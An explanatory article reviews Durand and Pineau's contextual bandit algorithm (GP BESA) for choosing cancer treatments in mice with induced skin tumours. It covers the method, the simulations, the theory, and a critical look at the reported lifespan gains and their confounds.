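# Audrey Durand and Joelle Pineau's contextual bandit study of adaptive cancer treatment in mice

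## What problem were Durand and Pineau trying to solve?

Between 2015 and 2018, the computer scientists Audrey Durand and Joelle Pineau worked with biologists at the University of Cyprus on an experiment in which a learning algorithm chose treatments for mice with skin tumours. Twice a week, laboratory staff measured a mouse's main tumour, entered its volume into a program and gave the mouse the recommended treatment, which was one of two drugs, both together, or nothing. The program based its recommendations on records of how earlier tumours had responded.

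Durand and Pineau's three-page paper for a 2015 symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, *Adaptive Treatment Allocation Using Sub-Sampled Gaussian Processes*, tested the method only in simulation, on a model built from data that the Cyprus group had already collected. By then they had passed the method to the laboratory and expected results within months, but the mouse experiment took two years. Durand, Achilleos and colleagues reported it in *Contextual Bandits for Adapting Treatment in a Mouse Model*, presented at the Machine Learning for Healthcare conference in August 2018. The experiment used ten mice, and the paper claimed that the treated animals lived longer. Durand's French-language doctoral thesis at Université Laval in Quebec, *Déclinaisons de bandits et leurs applications* (2018), covered the same experiment in its second chapter and added some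 details.

Pineau, who co-supervised the thesis, teaches computer science at McGill University and led Meta's Fundamental AI Research team until May 2025, according to University Affairs' *Former Facebook VP champions Canadian digital sovereignty*. She had worked on the cost of medical data before, and *Active Learning for Developing Personalized Treatment* (Deng, Pineau and Murphy, 2012) covers clinical trials in which an algorithm helps decide whom to recruit, when, and which treatment to assign. On the Cyprus side, Charis Achilleos gave the mice their treatments, and Demetris Iacovides and Katerina Strati were co-authors. The McGill bioengineer Georgios Mitsis was also a co-author. Durand is now an associate professor at Université Laval and holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair at Mila, the Quebec AI institute, according to CIFAR's page *Audrey Durand*.

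### The mice and the protocol

The biologists induced the tumours by painting two chemicals on the skin, a method laboratories have used for decades. The first, DMBA, causes mutations. The second, TPA, is an irritant that makes the mutated cells multiply. *Investigating Cutaneous Squamous Cell Carcinoma in vitro and in vivo*, a 2022 review, describes the usual course as a single dose of DMBA followed by TPA twice a week, with benign growths called papillomas appearing within 10 to 20 weeks and some of these becoming carcinomas within 20 to 50. Durand and colleagues kept applying TPA for the whole experiment, so the drugs had to work while TPA was still stimulating tumour growth. They report tumour volumes and lifespans but no tissue diagnoses, so it is unclear how many of the tumours had become malignant.

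With this method, tumours arise in the animal's own skin, under a working immune system. Many cancer experiments instead transplant tumour cells into mice whose immune systems cannot reject them. *Model-Based Tumor Growth Dynamics and Therapy Response in a Mouse Model* (Loizides, Iacovides and colleagues, 2015), an earlier study from the same laboratory, argued for the method on these grounds. The advantage matters more here because one of the two drugs acts through the immune system.

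A mouse entered the experiment when its largest tumour reached 3 mm. The laboratory killed it when that tumour reached 10 mm or when its general health was failing badly; Durand also lists the discovery of an internal tumour as a ground. In between, staff measured the tumours and assigned a treatment twice a week. There were four options, all at fixed doses:

- no treatment
- 5-fluorouracil (5-FU), a standard chemotherapy drug, at 100 mg per kg of body weight
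- imiquimod, a synthetic compound that modifies the immune response, at 8 mg per kg
- 5-FU and imiquimod together

Staff took the length and width of each tumour with calipers and converted them to a volume, on the assumption that the tumour is an ellipsoid:

volume = π/6 × (length × width)^(3/2)

The volume of a round tumour is π/6 times the cube of its diameter, so a tumour 3 mm across has a volume of about 14 cubic millimetres, and one 10 mm across has about 524. These figures, and the calculations that follow from them, are not in the papers. Between entry and the size limit, the largest tumour grows 37-fold, a little over five doublings.

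The time a tumour takes to double five times varies widely between mice. In the eight untreated mice that Loizides and colleagues followed, estimated doubling times ranged from about 6 to 55 days. A tumour that doubles steadily every 8 days grows from 3 mm to 10 mm in six weeks, which allows about a dozen measurements at two a week. One that doubles every 24 days takes about 18 weeks and allows three times as many. Slowing a tumour's growth therefore lets researchers collect much more data from each mouse.

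### What random treatment produced

Before any algorithm chose a treatment, the laboratory ran a phase in which staff picked a treatment at random for each mouse at every visit, regardless of tumour size. The papers call this a randomised clinical trial, although in the usual kind each patient stays in one treatment group.

The plan was six mice with three tumours each, 18 in all. (The 2015 paper and the thesis give "up to three" per mouse.) Durand and colleagues then excluded one mouse whose tumours took too long to grow, two tumours that disappeared after early treatment, and one that merged with a new growth, leaving 12 tumours in five mice. They attributed the losses to unpredictable biology, which is reasonable, but the slow-growing mouse and the two vanished tumours were good outcomes for the animals. Leaving them out biases the remaining data towards fast growth and weak response.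 Neither the paper nor the thesis discusses this.

The 12 tumours gave 163 records, each containing the volume at one visit, the treatment given that day, and the volume at the next measurement. Of these records, 42 were for no treatment, 66 for 5-FU, 24 for imiquimod and 31 for the combination, whereas equal odds would give about 41 each. Durand and Pineau do not state the odds or explain the unequal counts.

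The dataset's 163 records are also not independent. Each mouse received one treatment at a time, which applied to all its tumours. With an average of 2.4 tumours per mouse, the records reflect roughly 70 separate treatment draws. Tumours on the same animal also tend to grow alike. Loizides and colleagues found that in seven of their eight untreated mice the three tumours were either all fast-growing or all slow-growing, although their formal test of the difference between mice fell just short of the usual significance threshold (p = 0.07). Successive records also come from the same tumour a few days apart, so a change after imiquimod may be partly due to 5-FU given the week before. The evidence on how a tumour of a given size responds to a given drug comes from only five animals.

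Durand and Pineau were concerned that allocating treatments at random produced too little data, especially on large tumours. A mouse often gets a poor treatment this way. Its tumours then grow exponentially, the animal deteriorates quickly, and the laboratory has to kill it after relatively few visits, so it contributes fewer records. Because the tumours grow so fast, few of those records are from the larger sizes. Only 42 of the 163 records came from tumours above 70 cubic millimetres, roughly 5 mm across, which leaves little evidence about how to treat advanced disease.

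The complaint seems right, though random allocation is only part of the cause. A tumour that doubles at a steady rate as it grows from 3 mm to 10 mm spends half that time below 86 cubic millimetres, a sixth of its final volume. This holds under any treatment policy that leaves the growth exponential. A better policy can slow the growth, which adds visits, including visits at the larger sizes.

In the second experiment, the adaptive phase, the algorithm chose the treatments. Durand and colleagues present this phase as a way to collect data more efficiently, with more of the data coming from promising treatments. They were not trying to cure the mice. Durand says she wants the mice to live longer because longer lives yield more data, which she wants to use later to work out personalised treatment policies.

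### Treatment choice as a contextual bandit

Durand and Pineau had to state the choice as a mathematical problem before an algorithm could make it. They used the contextual bandit, in which a learner repeatedly sees a situation, picks one of several actions, and observes only that action's result. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces a row of machines with different unknown payouts and has to find the good ones while paying to play. In the contextual version, the payouts also depend on something the gambler can see before choosing a machine.

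In the mouse experiment, the context is the tumour's volume, measured before a treatment is chosen. The actions are the four treatments. The reward, which the algorithm is designed to maximise, is minus the tumour volume at the next measurement. If a mouse with a tumour of 100 cubic millimetres gets imiquimod and the next measurement is 120, the reward is −120. A next measurement of 90 would have given a better reward, −90. Nobody finds out how the same tumour would have responded to 5-FU on the same day.

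If x is the tumour volume at a visit and f(a, x) is the average reward of treatment a at that volume, then the observed reward is f(a, x) plus random noise. The function f is unknown for all four treatments, so the learner has to estimate it from noisy records.

In 2015, Durand and Pineau had defined the reward as the reduction in tumour volume. The later definition ranks the treatments in the same order for a tumour of a given size, because the two rewards differ by that size, which is the same for all four treatments.

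The standard measure of failure is regret: the total expected reward lost by not always taking the best action for the context. Over T decisions,

R(T) = Σₜ [ maxₐ f(a, xₜ) − f(aₜ, xₜ) ]

where xₜ is the volume at decision t and aₜ the treatment chosen. If the best treatment for a certain tumour would on average leave it at 110 cubic millimetres, and the learner picks one that would on average leave it at 125, that decision adds 15 to the regret. A learner that picks at random forever goes on adding regret at the same average rate, while one that is learning adds less and less. Computing regret requires the true functions f, so it is possible in a simulation and impossible in a mouse.

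Keeping regret low means balancing exploration (trying actions to learn about them) against exploitation (using the action that looks best so far). A laboratory that switched to the combination after two good results might never discover that imiquimod alone does better on small tumours. If it instead kept testing all four options equally, it would repeat the random phase, with the early deaths that the authors wanted to avoid.

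This reward ignores side effects, although failing health was one of the grounds for killing a mouse. It also does not measure what Durand and Pineau said they wanted, which was records from a wide range of tumour sizes. They expected that smaller tumours at each step should mean slower growth, a longer life, and therefore more visits before and during the late stage. That is plausible for treatments that delay growth, but a treatment that held tumours at 4 mm indefinitely would earn an excellent reward and produce no late-stage records.

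### Why only one step ahead

Cancer treatment involves a sequence of decisions, and the natural tool for such problems is full reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm weighs each action by its effect on everything that follows. Durand and colleagues cite earlier work applying it to HIV, epilepsy, anaemia and other diseases, but they had too little data to use it for the mice. Planning a sequence of treatments requires knowing how tumours of every size respond to each treatment, since tumours may pass through any of those sizes during treatment, and most of the data from the random phase came from small tumours. They used the bandit partly to collect the data that full reinforcement learning would need.

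Treating the problem as a contextual bandit distorts it. A contextual bandit assumes that the learner's last action doesn't affect the next context, as with successive visitors to a website. But in a mouse, the tumour volume that serves as the reward for Monday's treatment is also the context for Thursday's. Durand acknowledges this and calls the formulation a myopic approximation of a reinforcement learning problem, since it optimises only the next state. Such an algorithm will choose a drug that shrinks the tumour by the next visit over one that works better but more slowly, and it cannot hold a drug back for later or account for future resistance. It is hard to tell from the published data whether these limits mattered over the mice's lifetimes, but slow effects are a real possibility because the options included an immune-modifying drug.

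Delayed feedback was another difficulty. In the usual bandit problem, the learner receives each result before making its next choice. Here, for logistical reasons, the staff treated mice in groups of two or three, and the algorithm received a group's records only after every mouse in the group had died. It therefore made many decisions before receiving the results of earlier ones. The ten mice formed four groups, so in two years the algorithm had three chances to learn from one group before treating the next.

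Delay causes problems for algorithms that always give the same answer to the same data. Until the records are updated, such an algorithm recommends one fixed treatment for each tumour size. If that treatment is wrong, every mouse in the group gets it at that size, and the group's records contain no alternative to compare it with. A randomised algorithm can vary the treatment at a given size, which spreads the risk and provides comparisons. Durand and colleagues cite Olivier Chapelle and Lihong Li's earlier finding that randomised methods cope better with delay as a reason for developing their own randomised algorithm, GP BESA.

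## How does the algorithm choose a treatment, and how did it do in simulation?

GP BESA uses Gaussian process regression, an existing statistical method, to estimate how a tumour of a given volume will respond to each treatment. A rule from an earlier bandit algorithm, BESA (Best Empirical Sampled Average), selects which past records go into each estimate. All of the deliberate exploration comes from this rule.

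### Estimating a response from noisy records

Suppose a laboratory has two dozen records of tumours treated with imiquimod and wants to predict the response of a tumour of 50 cubic millimetres. Probably none of the records is at exactly 50. Records at 45 and 55 should count for a lot, and a record at 200 for very little. A Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions, makes this precise. Before any data come in, the unknown curve has an expected value of zero at every volume, and a function called the kernel sets how closely its values at two volumes go together. In 2015 Durand and Pineau used the squared exponential kernel:

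k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

Here x and x′ are two tumour volumes, s² is the kernel variance (how far the curve tends to be from zero), and ℓ is a length that sets how quickly the correlation between the curve's values falls as the volumes get further apart. If ℓ is 30, the curve's values at 50 and 60 have a correlation of 0.95, and its values at 50 and 100 have a correlation of 0.25.

Once there are N records for a treatment, the best estimate of its curve is the posterior mean:

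m(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

- y is the column of the N observed rewards (minus the next volumes).
- k(x) is the column of N kernel values between the current volume x and the volume in each record, and the ᵀ turns it into a row.
- K is the N × N table of kernel values between every pair of recorded volumes.
- σ² is the variance of the noise in a single result.
- I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so σ²I adds the noise variance to the diagonal of K.

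The result is a weighted sum of past rewards. Records close to x get more weight, and the inverse matrix keeps near-identical records from each counting as independent evidence. The same quantities also give a posterior variance, k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k(x), which GP BESA does not use. This variance is small where records are dense and large where there are none.

Durand and Pineau gave each of the four treatments its own Gaussian process because they had no natural measure of similarity between treatments, and because one drug's effect might change more abruptly with tumour size than another's. As a result, a record for 5-FU does not affect the estimate for 5-FU plus imiquimod, although the two treatments share a drug. That seems a real loss of information when there are so few records.

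### Comparing treatments on equal numbers of records

The simplest way to use these estimates would be to fit each process to all its records and give the treatment with the highest posterior mean, but that would involve no deliberate exploration.

Baransi, Maillard and Mannor introduced BESA in 2014 to address this problem in bandits without contexts. They argued that comparing an average of 50 results with an average of three is unfair because the two are not equally reliable. BESA therefore draws three of the 50 at random and compares their average with that of the other three. According to *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015), BESA performed about as well as well-tuned Thompson sampling (described below) and needed no knowledge of how the rewards were distributed. However, a naive implementation took 2 to 20 times as long to run.

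GP BESA replaces the averages with Gaussian process estimates. To choose between treatments a and b for a tumour of volume x, the program goes through four steps:

1. Count the past records for a and for b, and call the smaller count N.
2. Draw N records of each treatment at random, without replacement. The treatment with fewer records keeps them all.
3. Fit a Gaussian process to each set of N records and compute its posterior mean at x.
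4. Choose the treatment with the higher value. In the 2015 version, a tie goes to the treatment with fewer records.

With four treatments, the program runs a knockout tournament of two matches and a final between the winners. The treatments enter in random order to avoid bias. Each decision takes six Gaussian process fits. Using the records from the random phase, a match between 5-FU and imiquimod would include all 24 records for imiquimod and 24 chosen at random from the 66 for 5-FU.

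The program explores because of the random draw in step 2. A treatment that has done well collects more records, so the program compares it with a less-tried treatment using only a small random sample of those records. Sometimes the sample makes the successful treatment look worse than it is, and the less-tried one wins. As the less-tried treatment collects records, N grows and the estimates become more stable, so it wins less often unless it really is better.

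The algorithm draws a new sample of records at every decision, so its recommendations for a given tumour volume vary even while feedback is delayed. One limitation, which the papers do not mention, is that two treatments with equally many records both keep all of them, so the comparison between them has a fixed result. The amount of randomness therefore depends on how uneven the counts are, which has little to do with how uncertain the comparison is.

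The fairness argument also weakens once there are contexts. Durand and colleagues say that equal numbers of records give estimates with comparable confidence intervals, which is true for plain averages with similar noise. But the confidence interval of a Gaussian process estimate for a 200 cubic millimetre tumour depends on how many records come from tumours near that size, and two treatments with 24 records each may differ greatly in that number.

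### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A tumour measures 50 cubic millimetres, the kernel is squared exponential with a length scale of 30, and the noise variance is a quarter of the kernel variance. Treatment A has one record, of a tumour that grew from 50 to 60. Treatment B has three records: 50 to 40, 100 to 130, and 60 to 75.

The smaller count is one, so the program compares one record of each treatment. With a single record at volume x₁ and reward y₁, the posterior mean reduces to

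m(x) = y₁ × exp(−(x − x₁)² / 2ℓ²) / 1.25

A's record is at exactly 50, so A scores −60 / 1.25 = −48. B's score depends on the draw:

| Record drawn for B | Score of B at 50 | Score of A at 50 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 40 | −32 | −48 | B |
| 100 to 130 | −26 | −48 | B |
| 60 to 75 | −57 | −48 | A |

B wins two times in three. If the program used all three of B's records, B would score −45 and win every time, so A can get another trial here only because of the draw.

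In the middle row of the table, B oddly gets its best score from its worst result, a tumour that grew by 30 per cent. That record is far from 50, so it has little effect on the prediction, and a Gaussian process with a mean of zero predicts values closer to zero where it has little information. Since the reward is minus the next volume, zero means that the tumour has vanished. The usual remedy is to centre the data by subtracting an average before fitting and adding it back afterwards. If the program uses the average next volume of all four records, about 76, then A scores −63 and B scores −47, −87 or −75, so B wins only one time in three.

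Durand and Pineau do not report whether they centred their data. If they did not, the algorithm would have overestimated the reward of treatments with few records near the current volume. This would have acted as an unplanned bonus for trying them. The effect would be small if the fitted kernel lengths were long, but the papers do not report those either. In 2015, the reward was the reduction in volume, so a prediction that fell back to zero meant no change in volume, which is a much milder assumption.

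### The rival methods

Durand and Pineau compared GP BESA with two established methods, both of which use the posterior variance that GP BESA leaves out. CGP-UCB, which Krause and Ong proposed in 2011, adds a bonus for uncertainty to each estimate and picks the treatment with the highest total:

mₐ(x) + βₜ sₐ(x), with βₜ = √(2 ln(4t²π² / 6δ))

Here mₐ(x) is the posterior mean for treatment a, sₐ(x) is its posterior standard deviation, t is the decision number and δ is a small probability, which Durand and Pineau set to 0.1. This formula is from Durand's thesis. The conference paper prints the variance instead of the standard deviation, probably by mistake, because a variance is in squared units and adding it to a volume makes no sense. If the program also used the variance, the bonuses would have been far too large and the comparison unfair to CGP-UCB.

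Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, draws one random value from each treatment's posterior distribution and picks the treatment with the highest value. The chance of picking a treatment therefore equals the probability that it is the best one, given the data and the model.

In the worked example, suppose s is 50 at the fifth decision. CGP-UCB scores A at 38 and B at 25, so it picks A. Thompson sampling picks B about 54 per cent of the time. GP BESA picks B 67 per cent of the time, and a rule with no exploration always picks B.

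### The simulations

To test the methods before using them on animals, Durand and Pineau built a simulator from the 163 records of the random phase. At each step, the simulator drew a tumour volume from an exponential distribution that starts at 3.42 cubic millimetres and has a mean of about 70. The algorithm chose a treatment, and the simulator returned the next volume from a curve fitted to that treatment's records, plus noise. The next step began with a new, unrelated tumour, so the simulation did not model growth from visit to visit or deaths. It tested whether the algorithm could find the best treatment for each tumour size, but could not show whether doing so would prolong a mouse's life.

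Durand and Pineau deliberately made the noise grow with tumour volume, as it did in the real records, although the Gaussian process formula assumes the same noise everywhere. This made the test harder. The gaps between treatments were also widest for large tumours, so mistakes were both most likely and most serious there.

In 2015, Durand and Pineau tested GP BESA, CGP-UCB and Thompson sampling in two simulations, one with cubic response curves and one with straight lines. In each, they ran every algorithm 20 times over 2,000 decisions. GP BESA had the lowest regret in both simulations. Thompson sampling did better with straight lines than with cubic curves but still did worse than GP BESA.

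In 2018 they compared GP BESA only with CGP-UCB, in 100 runs of 1,000 decisions, and gave both algorithms the same sequence of tumours in each run. They used linear, cubic and quartic curves, and the thesis adds quintic ones. GP BESA again had lower regret, and its results varied less from run to run. For the three models in the conference paper, a paired t-test on the final regret gave p below 10⁻⁵. The papers report regret only in plots, so the advantage is hard to quantify.

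The p-values rule out luck in the simulator's random draws. They don't measure how closely the simulator resembles a mouse, since all 100 runs for a given model used the same fitted curves. Some of those curves must be unreliable. For imiquimod, the researchers had 24 records, mostly from small tumours, to fit the six coefficients of a quintic. The treatment that comes out best for a large tumour in such a model may be largely an accident of the fit.

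The researchers also chose the kernel settings by maximum likelihood on the same 163 records. The algorithms therefore started with settings fitted to the simulation that tested them, an advantage they would not have with new mice. Both algorithms in the 2018 comparison shared these settings, so this inflates the performance of both and does not obviously favour GP BESA. The varying noise might favour GP BESA, because it makes the posterior variance wrong, and CGP-UCB relies on that variance while GP BESA does not. If that explains the result, it is a reason to prefer GP BESA, because real tumours also have uneven noise. Another possible explanation is the size of CGP-UCB's bonus. By the formula above, βₜ rises from 2.9 at the first decision to 6.0 at the thousandth, and a bonus of six standard deviations leads to a great deal of exploration. The papers do not report testing a smaller bonus.

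A more serious weakness is that the simulation returned each result immediately after the decision, a difference from the real experiment that Durand acknowledges in the thesis. Delayed feedback was the main argument for a randomised algorithm, and it would have been easy to simulate by withholding results until a batch of decisions was complete. The simulations therefore provide evidence that GP BESA can learn when feedback is immediate, but they don't test how it handles delays.

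The 2018 comparison also omits Thompson sampling, which matters for the same reason. Thompson sampling is randomised too, and it was the algorithm Chapelle and Li studied in their work on delay. Durand could have included it, since another chapter of her thesis develops a version based on kernel regression and proves a bound on its regret. The paper gives no reason for leaving it out. Another useful comparison would have been a rule that always picked the treatment with the highest posterior mean on all the records, because the difference between it and GP BESA would have shown how much the random draw contributed.

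Durand and colleagues said they were not claiming that GP BESA is better than CGP-UCB overall. They wanted to judge its potential for this application before using it on live animals. The simulations were reasonable evidence for that purpose, because the algorithm learned and performed competitively with a respected method.

### What theory guarantees

A simulation covers only the cases researchers choose to include, so bandit researchers also look for proofs that an algorithm's regret grows slowly. The usual target is growth in proportion to the logarithm of the number of decisions. Durand states in her thesis that GP BESA has no such guarantee.

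Plain BESA's inventors gave a proof of logarithmic regret for rewards between 0 and 1, but Aboutalebi, Precup and Schuster (2019), in *Learning Modular Safe Policies in the Bandit Setting with Application to Adaptive Clinical Trials*, point out that it rests on a lemma that nobody had proved. They also give a simple case in which BESA fails. One action always gives a reward of r, which is below 0.5. The other gives a random reward spread evenly between 0 and 1, so it is better on average. BESA tries each once. With probability r, the better action's first reward is below r. From then on, BESA compares that one result with one result of the fixed action, which is always r, so it chooses the fixed action every time and never tries the better one again.

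If r is 0.4, this happens in 40 per cent of runs, and each of those runs loses 0.1 per decision for ever. Aboutalebi and colleagues simulated the case 200 times for each of three values of r, and BESA's regret grew almost linearly. Their corrected version, BESA+, tries any action that it has used fewer than log t times by decision t, so it tries each action at least seven times in the first 1,000 decisions. They proved that its regret grows at most logarithmically, both for two actions and for larger tournaments.

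The example also contradicts a claim in Durand's thesis that BESA explores each action in proportion to its probability of being the best. The danger is probably smaller for GP BESA, because treatment results vary enough that an unlucky draw is nearly always possible, and two dozen records per treatment is a much safer start than one. Trouble is most likely with large tumours, where a treatment might have only one or two records, all of them bad. Forced trials would guard against that, but they would sometimes give a mouse a treatment that looks worse in the data.

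Later subsampling algorithms have stronger theoretical guarantees. Chan (2017), in *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, compares the most-used action's worst run of consecutive results with the averages of its challengers. With a small number of forced trials, this achieves the lowest possible regret growth for a broad class of reward distributions. Baudry, Kaufmann and Maillard (2020), in *Sub-sampling for Efficient Non-Parametric Bandit Exploration*, draw a random block of consecutive results instead, and reach the same optimum for three common distributions without forced trials. They also found that, with more than two actions, BESA's knockout tournament did much worse than comparing every challenger with the current leader. GP BESA used the tournament for its four treatments, so changing the format may have been an easy way to improve it. Baudry, Russac and Cappé (2021), in *On Limited-Memory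 Subsampling Strategies for Bandits*, showed that using the leader's most recent results also works, but that rule is deterministic, so it would lose the variety needed when feedback is delayed.

None of these three algorithms uses contexts. In 2021 Ai, Huang and Yu extended subsampling to contexts in *A non-parametric solution to the multi-armed bandit problem with covariates*. They divided the contexts into bins, treated each bin as an ordinary bandit problem, and showed that regret then grows at a nearly optimal rate for a standard family of distributions. For the mice, that would mean a separate comparison for each range of tumour sizes, and 163 records would leave little data for each. Kernel methods, which share information between sizes, can also have guarantees. The statistician Yuhong Yang and a co-author analysed the regret of a randomised rule based on kernel estimates.

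No newer contextual algorithm seems to explore by subsampling the way GP BESA does. *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features* (2026) combines subsampling with contextual bandits, but it uses Thompson sampling to explore.

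## Did the mice live longer because their treatment adapted?

In the adaptive phase, the laboratory divided the ten mice by order of birth into groups A (two mice), B (three), C (two) and D (three). Because feedback was delayed, the program used the same data to choose treatments for every mouse in a group. For group A, those data came from the random phase. By group D, the program would have had 339 records, about half from the earlier adaptive groups, assuming it kept the old ones.

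Durand and colleagues compared the lifespans of these ten mice with those of twelve others: three untreated mice, the five from the random phase, and four that received 5-FU every time. In her thesis, Durand describes each of the three comparison groups as an available data set, which suggests the laboratory had collected the data beforehand. Neither the paper nor the thesis mentions assigning mice to strategies at random.

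### What the "more than 50%" compares

The adaptive mice generally outlived the mice in all three comparison sets, of which the 5-FU set did best. The adaptive mice's lifespans varied far more than those in the other sets. Durand and colleagues explain this variation by breaking the ten adaptive mice down into groups. They report that lifespans rose after each update of the program's records, with group D living longest, and that mice within a group became more alike.

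The paper reports lifespans only in box plots, on an axis marked from 50 to 150 days, and does not define the day on which the count begins. The count is more likely to start at entry into the experiment than at birth. In earlier work at the same laboratory, Loizides and colleagues applied the first carcinogen when mice were seven to eight weeks old, so a mouse that died 50 days after birth would hardly have started the protocol.

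The study's best-known result is a gain in lifespan of more than 50 per cent. In the body of the paper, this is the difference between the four mice on constant 5-FU and the three mice in group D. According to the thesis, the comparison uses medians. The median of three lifespans is the middle one, and the median of four is the average of the middle two, so the figure is calculated from the lifespans of three mice.

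The abstract makes a broader claim, that the approach extends life by more than 50 per cent compared with no treatment, random allocation and constant chemotherapy. Most readers would take this to describe all ten mice. The wording is partly defensible, because 5-FU was the best of the three comparison strategies, so group D must have beaten the other two by at least as much. But group D was less than a third of the adaptive phase, and neither text gives a percentage for the whole phase. In the general conclusion of her thesis, Durand says the gain was "up to 50%", which conflicts with "more than" but makes it clearer that the figure describes the best group.

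### What the program chose

The treatments changed a lot between the random phase and group A, and much less after that. The counts below are from the two papers, and the percentages are calculated from them.

| | None | 5-FU | Imiquimod | Both | Total | Any imiquimod | Any 5-FU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random phase | 42 | 66 | 24 | 31 | 163 | 34% | 60% |
| Group A | 3 | 3 | 10 | 24 | 40 | 85% | 68% |
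| Group B | 6 | 6 | 24 | 50 | 86 | 86% | 65% |
| Group C | 2 | 3 | 19 | 26 | 50 | 90% | 58% |
| Group D | 1 | 5 | 39 | 40 | 85 | 93% | 53% |

By group D, the program had almost stopped recommending that mice go untreated, and it chose imiquimod alone about as often as the combination. Durand and colleagues describe this as a tendency to alternate between the two, and suggest it could be a way to avoid drug resistance.

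That reading does not fit the algorithm, because GP BESA has no information about the mouse's previous treatment and so cannot alternate systematically. It also cannot choose treatments to prevent later resistance, because it looks only one visit ahead. But when two treatments look about equally good, the random draw of records decides between them. The choice then changes about half the time, which can look like alternation over a few weeks.

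If this is what happened, the even split in group D means the program could barely distinguish imiquimod from the combination. Its records would then show little short-term benefit from adding 5-FU. An even split could also arise if the program preferred one treatment for small tumours and the other for large ones. Mixing the two might still have slowed resistance by accident, but the study reports no measurements of resistance.

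### Better drugs or better choices?

The adaptive mice may have lived longer because imiquimod works and they got a lot of it. Giving every mouse imiquimod at every visit, without an algorithm, might have produced the same lifespans, but no mice received constant imiquimod, the constant combination, or the two in fixed alternation. The only single-treatment comparison used 5-FU alone, which the program rarely chose.

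Other experiments offer some support for this. In *Treatment with Imiquimod enhances antitumor immunity induced by therapeutic HPV DNA vaccination*, mice with transplanted tumours, five per group, had significantly smaller tumours on imiquimod alone than with no treatment. The evidence is weaker for a transplanted squamous cell skin cancer that more closely matches the Cyprus tumours. In *Intratumoral sustained release of resiquimod with ablative fractional laser induces efficacy*, Wiinberg, Melander and colleagues (2025) found that daily imiquimod cream delayed the growth of some of these tumours. The cream's efficacy did not differ significantly from that of a gel containing the related drug resiquimod, and the gel alone did not significantly prolong survival (p = 0.065). So imiquimod probably helps, but these results don't show that it could lengthen life by half.

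If imiquimod accounts for the gain, GP BESA was still useful, because it shifted treatment towards the better drug using 163 noisy records. But a single analysis of the random phase could have led to the same decision, without the twice-weekly choices or the updates between groups.

Even the first move towards imiquimod is a little puzzling. In 2015, Durand and Pineau reported that the policy learned from the random phase emphasised 5-FU for small tumours, but group A then received 5-FU alone at only 3 of 40 decisions. The change in the definition of the reward may have altered the policy, or "small" may have meant smaller than the 3 mm at which a mouse entered the experiment. The later texts do not discuss the discrepancy.

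Group A was already getting imiquimod 85 per cent of the time, so more imiquimod does not explain the improvement from group A to group D. The use of 5-FU, alone or with imiquimod, changed more, falling from 68 to 53 per cent of treatments. This could have helped the mice live longer, because chemotherapy is hard on healthy tissue as well as tumours, and failing health was a ground for killing a mouse. Cutting back on 5-FU may also reduce tumour control only slightly, since Loizides and colleagues estimated that it killed more tumour per unit of drug at 50 mg per kg than at 100 (p = 0.035).

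The same reasoning applies to the comparison behind the 50 per cent figure. If the four mice on constant 5-FU received it at every twice-weekly visit, as the thesis implies, they got it about twice as often as group D. Some of group D's advantage might then come from avoiding an overly harsh schedule. This argument fails if the four mice came from the earlier work by Loizides and colleagues, who gave the drug only once a week. Neither the paper nor the thesis makes clear whether they did.

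The treatment counts also allow a rough check on whether learning produced the gains. Groups A to D yielded 20, 29, 25 and 28 records per mouse. If each visit produced one record, for the main tumour, that is roughly 10, 14, 12 and 14 weeks of treatment. These figures do not show the steady rise that the authors describe. The large increase came between A and B, when the mix of treatments hardly changed. Between B and D the mix changed much more, with imiquimod alone rising from 28 to 46 per cent, but the number of records per mouse stayed about the same.

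That pattern does not fit well with the idea that better drug choices drove the improvement from group to group. The program might have become better at matching treatments to tumour sizes after group A without changing the totals, but it had only 40 new records to learn this from. The check is also limited because the paper does not report how many tumours it counted per mouse, and if some mice contributed several, records are a poor guide to lifespan. One long-lived mouse in group B could also raise the group's average without affecting its median.

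### One group after another

Even if the right comparison mice had existed, the groups would have lived at different times, and anything that changed in the laboratory over two years could have affected their lifespans. For instance, staff may have become better at handling sick animals, or a new batch of the tumour-promoting chemical may have been weaker. There is no evidence that either happened, but a gradual change of this kind would make later groups live longer than earlier ones, just as a program that learns would.

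This problem is well known in human trials. Some long-running trials add treatments along the way and compare them partly with control patients who joined earlier. *On the use of non-concurrent controls in platform trials*, a scoping review, warns that such comparisons can bias the estimates and produce more false positives if outcomes drift over time. In those trials, some control patients join at the same time as the treated ones, but the Cyprus study describes no such overlap.

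The mice were also grouped by birth. Those in the same group may be littermates and may share a cage, so whatever makes one of them live longer may affect the others too. The adaptive phase's ten mice would then give an effective sample size closer to four.

Staff judgement could also have affected the survival times. A tumour of 10 mm is a fairly objective endpoint, but "failing health" leaves staff some discretion, and the people giving the treatments knew which ones they were giving. Neither text describes blinding.

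The comparison with the random phase is also biased, because the researchers excluded a slow-growing mouse that might well have been the longest-lived in that phase. They report no exclusions among the ten adaptive mice. This bias doesn't affect the 50 per cent figure, which uses the 5-FU mice.

### How much could be luck?

Even without treatment, mice with these tumours differ greatly in how fast the tumours grow. Of the eight untreated mice that Loizides and colleagues followed, four had only fast-growing tumours and three had only slow ones. The eighth had two fast and one slow, and they put it in the slow group, so half the mice counted as slow. The evidence for a real difference between mice is only moderate, because tumours on the same mouse also varied a good deal.

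A mouse's lifespan depends mostly on its fastest-growing tumour, which is usually the first to reach the 10 mm limit. That tumour had a doubling time of 6 to 10 days in five of the eight mice and 19 to 24 days in the other three. With steady growth, it would go from 3 mm to 10 mm in about 5 to 7 weeks in the first five mice and 14 to 18 weeks in the other three. These times are approximate, and Loizides and colleagues got shorter doubling times when they fitted a simple exponential curve, but the same mice fell into the fast and slow groups. Without treatment, a mouse in the slow group might therefore live at least twice as long as one in the fast group, a bigger difference than the one reported for the adaptive phase. Treatment probably narrows the gap somewhat, since faster tumours responded more strongly to 5-FU.

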